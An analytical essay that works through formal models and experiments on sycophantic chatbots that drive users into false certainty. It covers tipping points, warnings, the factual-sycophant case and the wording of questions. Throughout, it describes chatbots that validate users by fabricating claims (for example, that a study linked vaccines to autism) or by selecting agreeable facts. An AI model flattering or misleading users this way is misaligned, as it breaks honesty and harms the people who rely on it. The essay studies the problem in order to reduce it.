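When there are only two hypotheses and users start with a good guess, most end up believing the true one, though not for a good reason. They do worse when there are many hypotheses. A user who starts out thinking twenty explanations are equally likely, when only one is true, has a 95% chance of becoming certain of a false one. Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction with a game that also has many possible answers, in which people try to guess the rule behind a series of numbers.

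### A chatbot that always takes the user's side

Chandra and colleagues' chatbot does not sample from the user's hypothesis. When it is being sycophantic, it picks whichever reply would raise her credence in that hypothesis the most. Their running example is a person who wonders whether vaccines are dangerous, when in fact they are safe. In that example, the four steps of a round might run like this:

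1. The user says that she is having doubts about the flu shot.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts, which Chandra and colleagues liken to the day's headlines. One might be that a study found no link between vaccines and autism, and the other that a child had a severe allergic reaction.
3. If the chatbot is being impartial, it reports one of the two headlines at random. If it is being sycophantic, it either reports the allergic reaction or falsely claims that the study did find a link.
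4. The user updates, and the next round starts from her new credence.

The *agreement rate*, π, is the share of replies in which the chatbot tries to validate the user rather than inform her. The other replies are impartial. The *naive user* always assumes that replies are impartial. In the simulations, she starts out 50% confident of the falsehood. Each fact supports the truth with probability 0.6 and the falsehood with probability 0.4, so she gives every reply a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in one direction or the other. For each of eleven values of π, Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted how many users ever became at least 99% confident of the falsehood, which they call a catastrophic delusional spiral.

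These rules are simple enough to follow by hand. If b is the user's credence in the falsehood, and so the chance that she voices it, then

chance that the next reply supports the falsehood = π × b + (1 − π) × 0.4

and each reply moves her log-odds by log 1.5, or 0.405. Take a chatbot with π = 1. At 50% the user is as likely to voice one view as the other. Say she voices the falsehood. The chatbot supports it, her log-odds go from 0 to 0.405, and her credence is 60%. In the second round she has a 60% chance of voicing the falsehood again. If she does, she moves to 0.811, or 69%. In the third round she might happen to voice the truth, which has a 31% chance, and the chatbot would then support that and put her back at 60%. Only the difference between the two counts matters:

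log-odds of the falsehood = 0.405 × (replies for it − replies against it)

Twelve net confirmations raise her confidence in the falsehood above 99%, just as twelve independent pieces of evidence would. Her belief starts reinforcing itself long before that, because at 90% confidence she states the falsehood and hears it confirmed in nine rounds out of ten. On average, a user becomes 99% confident in either the truth or the falsehood after about 17 rounds.

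With an impartial chatbot, spirals are very rare but possible, because a run of unlucky facts can point the wrong way. The settings imply a rate of at most 0.8%. Chandra and colleagues found significantly more spirals at π = 0.1, when only one reply in ten is sycophantic, and the chance would be about 3.3% if the conversation had no limit. In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) reran the model with 5,000 shorter conversations of 50 rounds at each rate. Spirals occurred in 44.5% of them at π = 0.8 and 50.6% at π = 1, so one honest reply in five evidently does little to protect the user.

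At π = 1, the rate in Chandra and colleagues' own simulations is also one half. The user receives no information about the world, so she is as likely to become certain of the falsehood as of the truth. They say the outcome depends on the opinion she first expressed. This is a little too strong, since she may voice the opposite view in the next round. Calculating from the same rules gives about a 74% chance that a user ends up certain of her first opinion.

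The count includes anyone who reaches 99% certainty in the falsehood even once. This matters most at low agreement rates. When π is 0.1 and the user is 99% sure of the falsehood, the next reply has only a 46% chance of supporting it, so her certainty would tend to fade if she kept talking. When π is 0.8, the chance is 87%, so her certainty would not tend to fade.

Chandra and colleagues' other chatbot, which errs at random, misled fewer users than the sycophant did. At π = 1 its replies are coin flips, and the user's belief would drift past 99% confidence in the wrong answer in about 23% of 100-round conversations, compared with 50% with the sycophant.

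### Two kinds of agreement and the sceptical user

All of those users started at 50%. A person who sensibly doubts a wild idea starts much lower, and the outcome then depends heavily on which kind of agreement the chatbot uses. The table below applies each rule to the same evidence, assuming that every reply is sycophantic and the conversation has no length limit. The figures are calculated from the two papers' assumptions and do not appear in either paper.

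| Starting credence in the falsehood | End up certain of it if the chatbot samples from the stated hypothesis | End up certain of it if the chatbot always gives the most supportive reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 20% | 1.3% |
| 30% | 30% | 9% |
| 40% | 40% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 74% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.98% |

The middle column follows from Batista and Griffiths' result. If every credence ends at 0 or 1 and the average stays at 10%, then 10% of the credences must end at 1.

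The right-hand column takes more work. Let f(n) be the chance that a user ends up certain of the falsehood once she has had n net confirmations of it. Starting from 10%, her odds at that point are oₙ = 1.5ⁿ/9. She moves up with probability oₙ/(1 + oₙ) and down otherwise, so f(n) is the average of f(n + 1) and f(n − 1) with those weights. Rearranging gives

f(n + 1) − f(n) = [f(n) − f(n − 1)] ÷ oₙ

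Each gap is the previous gap divided by the current odds. If the gap between f(0) and f(1) counts as 1, the gaps above it are 6, 24, 64, 114, 135, 107, 56, 20, 5 and so on, for a total of about 531.4 including the 1. The gaps below it are 0.111, 0.008 and then almost nothing, for a total of 0.12. Since f rises from 0 to 1 over the whole range, f(0) is 0.12/531.5, or 0.02%, which is about one user in 4,400.

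The reason is that a doubter mostly expresses doubt. A user with 10% credence in an idea tells the chatbot nine times out of ten that it is probably false, and a chatbot that always agrees with her says she is right. After one round, her average credence drops to 7.6%. A chatbot that samples from her hypothesis contradicts her much more often, and these contradictions mislead some doubters, though they look like a sign of independence. This chatbot also works more slowly, taking 59 rounds on average to move a user from 50% credence to 99% confidence that the idea is true or that it is false.

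The comparison between conditions must change for a user this sceptical, although Chandra and colleagues write that a higher starting credence in the truth lowers the rate of spirals everywhere without changing how the conditions compare. By the same calculation, among users who start with 10% confidence in the falsehood, about 0.1% would at some point reach 99% with an impartial chatbot. The figure rises to about 0.3% with π at 0.5 but falls to 0.02% at π = 1, so a completely sycophantic chatbot is safer for her than an impartial one. The chatbot that errs at random would bring far more of these users to 99%, about 9% within 100 rounds.

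Brooks was a sceptic, at least at first, so the model doesn't fit his case well, mostly because step 1 treats a message as a report of what the user believes. People also write about an idea because it excites or worries them. Someone who thinks a theory has a 10% chance of being right may still bring it up in every message, and a question such as "could this be real?" raises the theory just as a statement would. If the chatbot supports whatever idea the user raises, 17 replies increase that user's confidence from 10% to over 99%.

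Batista and Griffiths' result also depends on how the user's belief turns into a message, which is the function m(b) in the coupled system. If users who start with a 10% belief in the falsehood always named the hypothesis they thought more probable, about 5% of them would end up certain of the falsehood under the sampling rule, and none would if the chatbot always gave the most supportive reply. The function therefore matters at least as much here as the user's reasoning, but neither model bases it on data.

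### What "ideal" means

Bayes' rule specifies how a person should update her belief given the likelihoods, but not what the likelihoods are. To judge how probable a reply would be if the claim were false, she needs a view of how the chatbot chooses its replies, and the naive user's view is wrong. United Nations University's *the echo chamber in your pocket* therefore overstates what "ideal Bayesian" means when it explains Chandra and colleagues' title to general readers by describing such a person as someone who, by definition, "should be immune to manipulation."

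Suppose π is 0.5, the user knows it, and she has just voiced the falsehood. The chatbot then agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 if it is false. The correct likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.7, or 1.14, but the naive user applies 1.5. Twelve agreeing replies would raise the better-informed user's belief in the claim from 50% to 83%, and the naive user's to 99%. At π = 1 the correct ratio is 1.

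Ville's inequality, a standard theorem in probability, also limits how often any source can mislead a Bayesian who knows exactly how it chooses what to report. If she starts at even odds, she has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% certain of a falsehood, whatever the source's strategy. A spiral rate of 50% is therefore possible only if she is mistaken about the source, so "even in ideal Bayesians" must refer to people who calculate perfectly from a false assumption.

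Both papers acknowledge the assumption. Batista and Griffiths write that a rational user will be misled if she wrongly assumes that the chatbot samples from the true distribution. Chandra and colleagues call their user naive. They also simulate a user who suspects sycophancy and tries to estimate its rate, and she spirals much less often but still sometimes does.

Whether the assumption is reasonable is harder to settle. Most people know little about how developers train a chatbot, and one that has given good answers about tax forms and recipes has earned some trust. But the naive user gives sycophancy a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise under Bayes' rule. Even if the false claim were true and the chatbot impartial, each reply would have only a 60% chance of supporting it, so twelve supporting replies in a row would occur about once in 460 conversations. A reasoner who was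 ideal in a fuller sense would have given sycophancy some probability, and those twelve replies would make her question the chatbot at least as much as they convinced her of the claim.

The user would have less to notice if the chatbot sampled from her hypothesis, because the evidence, including any contradictions, would arrive in the proportions she expects. The only sign of sycophancy would be that the replies tend to favor whatever she has just said, and even that would disappear if she always named the same hypothesis. The naive assumption would then be wrong, but nothing in the conversation could show her that. This makes Batista and Griffiths' chatbot a better example than Chandra and colleagues' of how a user can be wrong without being at fault.

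Some people could resist a sycophantic chatbot better than the naive ideal user. Her arithmetic is better than anyone's, but she doesn't suspect that chatbots flatter, as many people do. A stubborn person who gives every reply half its proper weight would also need 23 net confirmations where she needs 12. Chandra and colleagues treat the ideal user as an upper limit on how well people could resist, and Konigsberg credits her with every advantage over real humans, but neither claim holds for the naive user.

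Some evidence suggests that the suspicion is common. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) presents a simple model in which users who expect sycophancy allow for it and extract whatever information the chatbot's advice contains. In that model, sycophancy distorts choices only when it exceeds what users are used to or when they are naive about it. This fits the paper's experiment with 1,500 people, in which talking to a measurably sycophantic chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together. Participants made assigned decisions, such as how to invest or how much to give away, and a correction that works for those might not work for someone who spends three weeks discussing their own theory with a chatbot.

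The chatbot may make a similar mistake. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) models an AI system that learns from feedback favoring agreement over correctness and can represent human preferences only in a simplified way. Agreeing is then rational given what the system can represent. Together, the two analyses imply that the conversation can go wrong without either party reasoning badly.

The user's mistake can also spread to other people. Konigsberg extends Chandra and colleagues' model with a listener, who talks to the naive user for ten rounds after the user's conversation with the chatbot has ended. The user doesn't flatter the listener and honestly reports evidence of the kind she now expects to see. The listener treats the user as an ordinary informant and updates by Bayes' rule. On average, the listener's credence in the truth ends up 11.4 percentage points lower when the chatbot was fully sycophantic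 than when it was impartial. The listener repeats the user's error by treating something that began as the user's own opinion as fresh evidence.

### Rational polarization

The idea that careful reasoners can be driven apart is older than chatbots. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed set of studies, and each side reported becoming more convinced of its own view. Psychologists long took this as a plain case of bias. Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp disputed that in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (2014), showing that two people can both follow Bayes' rule, see the same evidence and move in opposite directions if they differ in another belief that affects what the evidence means. Suppose two readers see the same newspaper report that a policy works. One thinks the paper is right 60% of the time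 on such questions, and the other thinks 40%. The report has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for the first reader and 0.67 for the second, so the first becomes more confident that the policy works and the second becomes less confident.

Chandra and colleagues place their model in this tradition, but its users reach different beliefs for a different reason. They all start with the same beliefs and interpret every reply in the same way, but their evidence differs because each unknowingly helps to choose her own. If two of these users compared notes, they would find that they agree about the chatbot but have received opposite reports from it, whereas Jern and colleagues' readers would find that they disagree about the newspaper.

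Kevin Dorst's *Rational Polarization* (2023) goes further and defends people who can predict their own polarization. Ordinarily, a Bayesian cannot expect her credence to move in a particular direction, because if she did, she should move it already. Dorst argues that this does not hold when evidence is so ambiguous that even a rational person should be unsure how to respond to it, and that predictable polarization can then be reasonable.

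A naive user with 10% credence in the falsehood expects the next reply to leave her at 10% on average, as Bayes' rule requires. An observer who knows that the chatbot always agrees with her can predict an average of 7.6%, or 61.5% if she starts at 60%. She can't predict these shifts because she doesn't know that the chatbot always agrees with her. If she did, she would no longer give its replies a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

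## Do true answers or warnings break the loop?

Chandra and colleagues simulated two remedies, separately and together. One warns the naive user that the chatbot may be flattering her, and the other stops the chatbot from making things up. Each greatly reduced the number of spirals, but neither brought it down to the level seen with an impartial chatbot. How much this matters depends on the size of the remaining risk and on whether real people respond to a warning as the simulated user does.

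### Selected truths

The *factual sycophant* says only true things but picks those that support the user's view. Chandra and colleagues intend it to model a chatbot that looks up facts and cites sources, but that its developers still trained to please. Their vaccine example has two true headlines, one about the study that found no link with autism and the other about the child's severe allergic reaction. The factual sycophant reports the reaction if the user has just voiced doubts about vaccines, and the study if she has just said that she trusts them.

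Vaccines are safe in this example, so each of the two headlines is reassuring with probability 0.6 and alarming with probability 0.4. Both are reassuring in 36% of rounds and both are alarming in 16%. In the other 48%, the chatbot picks the one that fits the user's view. A user who keeps voicing doubts gets alarming news 64% of the time, compared with 40% from an impartial chatbot. If vaccines were dangerous, an impartial chatbot would give her alarming news 60% of the time. The naive user takes the headlines for a fair sample, and they are slightly more alarming than she would expect even if vaccines were dangerous.

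Writing b for her credence in the falsehood, as before,

chance that the next reply supports the falsehood = π × (0.16 + 0.48 × b) + (1 − π) × 0.4

When b is 50%, this comes to 0.4 whatever π is, the same as for an impartial chatbot. The factual sycophant therefore does no harm on average to an undecided user. It harms a user who already leans toward the falsehood after an unlucky run of facts. At π = 1, most replies support the falsehood once her credence in it passes about 71%.

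The table shows the probability that a naive user who starts out 50% sure of the falsehood ever becomes 99% sure of it. The figures are calculated from the model's rules, with no limit on the length of the conversation.

| Agreement rate (π) | Chatbot may fabricate | Chatbot must tell the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |

Chandra and colleagues stopped their conversations after 100 rounds and found the same pattern. The factual sycophant caused far fewer spirals, but still significantly more than an impartial chatbot, even at π = 0.1.

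The size of the improvement depends on the chatbot having only two facts to pick from in each round, a setting chosen for convenience. With five facts, the chance that at least one supports the falsehood rises from 64% to 92%, and with ten it is over 99%. A factual sycophant could then support the user almost as reliably as one that makes things up. On a subject like vaccines, a chatbot with a search engine can find far more than ten true stories.

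A ban on false statements would have helped Brooks more than this suggests, because the chatbot could not have assured him that his discovery was real. It could still have flattered him, since praise can't be fact-checked.

### A user who suspects flattery

The *informed user* knows that replies may be sycophantic and estimates how often they are. Chandra and colleagues define her through a hierarchy of four levels:

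- Level 0 is an impartial chatbot.
- Level 1 is the naive user, who assumes that she is talking to the impartial chatbot.
- Level 2 is the sycophantic chatbot, which picks the reply that would most strengthen the naive user's stated view.
- Level 3 is the informed user, who knows how the sycophantic chatbot works and interprets its replies accordingly.

The chatbot does not adapt to being found out. It goes on choosing replies as if the informed user were naive. She knows everything about its method except π, and she starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She then updates her beliefs about the claim and about π together:

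new credence in (claim, π) ∝ P(reply | claim, π, what she said) × old credence in (claim, π)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so she calculates the right-hand side for every combination and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose she voices the falsehood in the first round to a chatbot that may fabricate, and it agrees. Averaged over all values of π, the chatbot agrees with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.7 if it is false, so her credence rises only from 50% to 53%, while a naive user's would rise to 60%. Her estimate of π also rises, from 0.5 to 0.56. If the chatbot contradicts her instead, she knows the reply was impartial, because a sycophantic one would have agreed. She gives it full weight, so her credence falls to 40%, and her estimate of π falls to 0.33. She now trusts the chatbot more, so she will give more weight to its agreement next time.

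This helps explain why a moderately sycophantic chatbot is the most dangerous for her. In the simulations, informed users spiraled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. From 0.6 upward the rate fell, because a chatbot that nearly always agrees is easy to detect. She then discounts what it tells her and stays near 50%, which protects her from the falsehood but keeps her from learning the truth. Random errors are harder to detect because they don't depend on what she said. At π = 0.8 and above, the chatbot that errs at random misled more informed users than the sycophantic one did.

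Combining the two remedies worked less well than warnings alone, because informed users spiraled more often with the factual sycophant than with the fabricating one. With the factual sycophant, their rate of spiraling kept rising with π and was significantly above the impartial level from π = 0.2. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selection is harder to detect than fabrication, and the model's numbers support this explanation. A user who voices each view half the time would hear agreement in 50% of rounds from an impartial chatbot and in 100% from one that fabricates whenever it needs to. A chatbot that always picks the most agreeable true fact would agree in 74%, which is much easier to mistake for honesty.

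If she voices only the falsehood, she may never be able to tell whether it is true. The factual sycophant with π = 1 supports her 64% of the time, but if her claim were true, a nearly honest chatbot with π = 1/6 would do the same. The two explanations therefore fit equally well however long she continues. She could tell them apart by arguing the other side, which the sycophant would support 84% of the time and the nearly honest chatbot only 44%. The model's user sometimes does this, but less often as she becomes convinced, which is when she most needs the test.

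The result also has a less worrying explanation. Once the informed user has identified a constant fabricator, its replies have a likelihood ratio of 1 and her belief stops moving. A supportive fact from a constant factual sycophant still has a ratio of 0.84/0.64, or 1.31. An unwelcome fact is even stronger evidence, because the chatbot reports one only when it has found nothing agreeable. She is right to keep learning from these replies, and anyone who learns from uncertain evidence will sometimes be misled by it. Counting only false certainties makes the factual chatbot look worse for her than it is, because the count leaves out the chance it gives her to discover the truth.

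### The prosecutor and the judge

Someone who knows the chatbot's strategy can still be misled by it, which may seem odd. Chandra and colleagues compare this to an example from an economics paper, *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor who wants convictions chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly. The judge would convict nobody without an investigation, and the guilty 30% after a perfect one.

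The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three out of every seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge knows how the investigation works, so she calculates that an incriminated defendant has a 50% chance of being guilty, and she convicts all 60. Her estimate still averages 30% across all the defendants, because it is 50% for 60 of them and zero for the other 40. Bayes' rule determines this average but not how her estimates are distributed around it, so the prosecutor can choose an investigation that brings her estimate to the point where she convicts for more defendants.

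The analogy shows that knowing a strategy doesn't make someone immune to it. But the prosecutor always wants a conviction, while the sycophantic chatbot supports whatever the user says, including the truth. The judge also knows exactly how the prosecutor investigates, whereas the informed user has to estimate π. More importantly, the judge is not deluded, because she convicts when the probability of guilt is 50% and knows that half the people she convicts are innocent.

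With a threshold of 99%, the prosecutor's advantage almost disappears. Suppose a chatbot were designed to make as many users as possible 99% sure of a claim that they initially give a 50% chance of being true. Its best strategy would be to endorse the claim whenever it is true, and in one of every 99 cases when it is false. If it endorsed false claims more often, a user who knew its strategy would no longer be 99% sure after an endorsement. Ville's inequality gives the same limit, and a chatbot designed only to be agreeable cannot exceed it when the user knows exactly how it works.

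### How much risk remains

The informed user doesn't know π, so the limit of one in 99 applies to her average risk across the values she considers possible, and her risk at some values can be higher. The simulation results are consistent with this limit. PPC Land, an advertising news site, notes that the vertical axis for informed users in Chandra and colleagues' graphs goes up to only 1.5%, compared with 60% for naive users. When the chatbot may fabricate and π = 0.5, knowing about sycophancy would therefore reduce the risk from about 31% to less than 1.5%.

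Chandra and colleagues are right that this is not a complete cure. They quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people." But the model's rates apply to long conversations about a question that the user starts out undecided about, and nobody knows how many of a billion users have such conversations. A rate of zero would also be the wrong target, because even someone whose confidence is well judged will be wrong about one in a hundred of the things she is 99% sure of.

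Warnings work very well within the model. But the model's informed user knows how the chatbot picks its replies and can calculate how much evidence they provide, and a real warning doesn't give people that knowledge or ability.

### What people do with a warning

People can't correct for flattery they don't notice. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), novices solved technical problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, and the vast majority could not tell their response styles apart. The novices were more perceptive about chatbots outside the study, and twelve described inconsistent answers that seemed to follow whatever the user said.

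Some people deliberately test chatbots for flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum from the second half of 2025. Users described proposing bad business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object, pretending to be someone else, and comparing its answers with those of other chatbots. These are good tests by the model's standards, because they show whether the replies depend on who is asking and what that person seems to believe. But forum posts can't show how common this testing is, since people who post about flattery have already noticed it. Not everyone who noticed the flattery objected to it, and some people dealing with trauma or isolation wanted the affirmation.

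Noticing the flattery may also not be enough to break the loop. Chandra and colleagues note that Brooks and Torres both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, yet continued to spiral. In other studies they cite, some people who detected flattery became sceptical, while others accepted it. One participant described the chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way."

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of warnings, an experiment with 2,610 people. Participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behavior as justified. One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout the conversation. The first said only that the chatbot was AI. The second added: "It may agree with and validate you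 even when you are wrong." The third also warned that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

The banner that mentioned only AI had no detectable effect. The other two lowered participants' moral trust in the chatbot by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and made it seem less objective. But participants remained about as sure that they had been in the right. The differences from the unlabeled group were 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance, and willingness to repair the relationship barely changed. These two banners may still have a small benefit, because the data are compatible with a reduction of up to 0.2 standard deviations in how right people felt. That is slightly more than the 0.15 that Ibrahim and colleagues had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

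This is a problem for the informed-user model, in which distrusting the chatbot and discounting its replies are the same thing. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, which the warnings did not change, or that people think flattery influences others more than themselves. The chatbot may also have given participants reasons they found convincing in their own right. A warning discredits the chatbot's opinion, but a good excuse for missing a friend's wedding is just as convincing whoever suggests it. The experiment was about quarrels, though, and people may find it easier to discount flattery about a factual question.

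Conlon and Schwardmann offer some support for that more hopeful view, since their sycophantic chatbot brought people's decisions closer together. But the convergence weakened when they made the chatbot more sycophantic, so participants apparently didn't fully correct for the extra flattery.

### Asking instead of telling

Changing the chatbot's input may work better than asking users to resist its replies. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta, and rephrased each one as a series of assertions. They gave both versions to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had two language models grade the replies for sycophancy. Replies to the questions showed almost none. Replies to the assertions scored 24 percentage points higher, and the scores rose as the wording went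 from a plain statement to a belief to a conviction.

In Chandra and colleagues' model, π stays the same throughout a conversation. These results suggest that it would rise as the user became more certain and began to assert what she had previously asked. Sycophancy fell more when Dubois and colleagues had a language model turn an assertion into a question before answering than when they told it not to be sycophantic. It fell most when a separate language model rewrote the assertion and passed on only the question.

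This method may not work in long conversations. Brooks asked ChatGPT whether his discovery was real, and it did not help him. Dubois and colleagues tested single messages, but Brooks asked after a long conversation in which he and ChatGPT had both treated the discovery as real. Rewriting his latest message would not have changed that earlier conversation. The experiment also measured only the chatbots' replies, so it doesn't show whether anyone's beliefs would have changed.

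Developers can also instruct a chatbot to put accuracy ahead of agreement, but users may not like the result. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini such an instruction and repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions. It was right 82% of the time, compared with 60% without the instruction. In a separate study, 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day work week with one of four versions of the chatbot. They rated the accuracy-first version less respectful, satisfying and trustworthy than the ordinary one. Those who talked to it were more likely to lose confidence in their opinions, but not significantly more likely to change them. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) likewise placed more trust in a sycophantic chatbot. If people distrust a chatbot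 because it disagrees with them, they may give its corrections too little weight or switch to one that agrees.

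## When does mutual reinforcement sustain itself?

Warnings and better instructions weaken the loop between user and chatbot but don't remove it. How much they help depends on whether the weakened loop dies out by itself. Dohnány and colleagues describe the loop in words, and their description is equally consistent with a user becoming slightly more confident before leveling off and with a user becoming certain. Determining which would happen requires a calculation.

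### Gain and stability

Engineers call feedback positive when it amplifies a change and negative when it reduces one. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that positive feedback doesn't always grow without limit. Whether it does depends on the *loop gain*, which is how much of a small change comes back around the loop as further change in the same direction. Suppose a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and each sound returns at half its strength. The returns are a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, so the total levels off at twice the original sound. With a gain of 0.9, it levels off at ten times the original. With a gain above 1, each return is louder than the last, and the sound builds into a howl.

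A belief lasts longer than a sound. In the updating rule given earlier, a user carries a share *a* of her old log-odds into the next round, and the chatbot's reply adds to it. If something nudges her slightly away from a point of balance, then

nudge after one round = (a + loop gain) × nudge before

The nudge grows if a plus the gain is more than 1. Someone who forgets a tenth of her log-odds every round has an a of 0.9, so the nudge grows only if the gain exceeds 0.1. A Bayesian forgets nothing, so her a is 1 and any positive gain makes the nudge grow.

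A point of balance is *stable* if the system returns to it after a small push, as a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl, and *unstable* if a small push grows into a larger movement away. A system with two stable states is *bistable*. The unstable point between them is a *tipping point*. On average, the system moves toward the truth from one side of it and toward the false belief from the other.

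### The tipping point in Chandra and colleagues' model

Chandra and colleagues ran simulations and did not derive a tipping point, but one follows from their settings. The figures in this part and the next are calculated from those settings and do not appear in the paper. As before, b is the user's credence in the falsehood. Every reply moves her log-odds by 0.405, so movement can be counted in replies.

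Taking the chance that the next reply supports the falsehood, given earlier, and subtracting the chance that it supports the truth gives

average step toward the falsehood = π(2b − 1) − 0.2(1 − π)

The first term comes from the sycophantic replies, which push the user toward whichever view she leans to. The second comes from the impartial replies, which pull her toward the truth with the same force whatever she believes. The two balance at

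b\* = 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − π)/π

With π at 0.5, the tipping point is 60%. One reply in favor of the falsehood brings an undecided user to that point, and a second takes her past it. With π at 0.2, the tipping point is 90%, and she needs six net confirmations to pass it. The tipping point reaches 100% at π = 1/6. Below that rate there is no tipping point, because the impartial replies outweigh the sycophantic ones even for a user who is almost certain of the falsehood. The feedback is still positive, since a surer user hears more agreement, but it is too weak to sustain a false belief.

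The same steps work for the factual sycophant. With two facts to pick from, its tipping point is

b\* = 0.5 + 0.208/π

This is below 100% only if π exceeds 5/12, or about 42%. With only two facts available to the chatbot, a ban on false statements therefore raises the threshold from one sycophantic reply in six to five in twelve. With k facts, the threshold is 0.1/(0.6 − 0.6ᵏ), which falls to 26% for three facts, 19% for five and 17% for ten, close to the one in six without the ban.

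| Agreement rate (π) | Tipping point if the chatbot may fabricate | If it picks from two true facts | If it picks from five true facts | If it samples from the user's hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90% | none | 98% | none |
| 0.5 | 60% | 92% | 65% | none |
| 0.8 | 52.5% | 76% | 56% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 71% | 54% | 50% |
| Threshold for π | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.5 |

The last column applies the calculation to a mixture of impartial replies and Batista and Griffiths' kind of sycophancy. The tipping point for this mixture is 1/(2π). Their model has no impartial replies, so nothing in it pulls a user toward the truth.

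Their result that the average credence never moves is compatible with a tipping point of 50% because the table describes average log-odds. Above 50%, a step down in log-odds lowers credence more than an equal step up raises it, so average log-odds can rise while average credence stays level. On the credence scale, the tipping point for a fabricating chatbot with π = 0.5 would be 67% instead of 60%. Log-odds is the better scale here because it determines whether certainty lasts.

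The threshold for a tipping point depends on the parameter values, which Chandra and colleagues fixed arbitrarily, although they write that their qualitative results do not depend strongly on them. If each fact supports the truth with probability q instead of 0.6, a fabricating chatbot creates a tipping point whenever π exceeds 1 − 1/(2q). For very telling facts, with q at 0.9, the threshold is 44%. It never rises above 50%, so if most replies are sycophantic, a naive user has a tipping point however informative the impartial ones are. When facts hardly bear on the question, the threshold is close to zero, although each reply then moves her less. Torres's belief that he lived in a false universe is an example, since it is hard to think of a headline that would count against it.

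### Spirals below the threshold

If π is 0.1, there is no tipping point, and an undecided user moves toward the truth by an average of 0.18 steps per round, where a step is the effect of one reply. As calculated earlier, about 3.3% of such users still become 99% certain of the falsehood at some point. Each reply moves the user a whole step toward the truth or the falsehood, more than five times the average movement, so a run of replies favoring the falsehood can easily outweigh that average. The average movement toward the truth also shrinks as the user becomes more confident in the falsehood, because she voices it more often and hears more agreement. At 99% certainty, it is 0.08 steps per round.

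Such a user does return to 50% if she keeps talking, but getting there from 99% certainty takes about 135 rounds on average, which is longer than a simulated conversation. Every spiral below the threshold eventually reverses, but that doesn't make the chatbot safe, because a person can do herself a lot of harm in 135 rounds. Above the threshold, some spirals never reverse, and their share grows with π. If π is 0.2, just above the threshold, about 47% of the users who reach 99% still return to 50%. If π is 0.5, fewer than one in 3,000 of those who reach 99% would ever settle on the truth.

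Chance matters above the threshold too, so nobody could tell from a transcript after which message the outcome was settled. With π at 0.5, a user exactly at the tipping point of 60% has a 47% chance of ending up certain of the falsehood, and a user at 69% has only a 64% chance.

### A continuous model

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, borrow a method from physics and treat belief as something that changes continuously. Their variable H is the log-odds of the falsehood, so it is zero at 50% credence and positive above that. Writing g for the loop gain (their own symbol is a), the equation is

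dH/dt = gH − r₂(eᴴ + 1) + r₁(e⁻ᴴ + 1)

The left-hand side is the speed at which H changes. The term gH is the chatbot's push, which grows with the user's conviction. The user slips into the false view on her own at rate r₁ and drops it at rate r₂. Without a chatbot, her credence settles at r₁/(r₁ + r₂).

Ghosh and colleagues define the gain as the product of how strongly the chatbot echoes the user and how much the user loves flattery, so reducing either to zero breaks the loop. They treat an informed user as someone whose love of flattery is about zero, so in their model knowing about sycophancy breaks the loop by definition. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment with warning labels suggests that people can know about flattery and still be moved by it.

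If r₁ and r₂ have the same value r, the equation simplifies to

dH/dt = gH − 2r sinh H

where sinh H is (eᴴ − e⁻ᴴ)/2. For small H, sinh H is almost equal to H, so a slight leaning grows if g is greater than 2r and fades if it is smaller. This is the rule from the microphone again, with the user's tendency to drift back to 50% in place of forgetting.

If r = 0.5, the threshold is g = 1. When g is 1.5, the chatbot's push and the user's restraint balance where 1.5H = sinh H, at H = 1.62 or −1.62, which correspond to credences of about 83.5% and 16.5%. A user's credence that starts at 51% rises to 83.5% and stays there, while one that starts at 49% falls to 16.5%.

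Crossing the threshold doesn't make the user certain, because the restraint grows exponentially with H while the chatbot's push grows only in proportion to H. Keeping a user at 99% confidence would take a gain of 10.8, more than ten times the threshold. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the pull toward the truth never strengthens, so a user past the tipping point tends to keep moving away from it. The models differ because they make different assumptions about the user, which neither group derived from observations of people.

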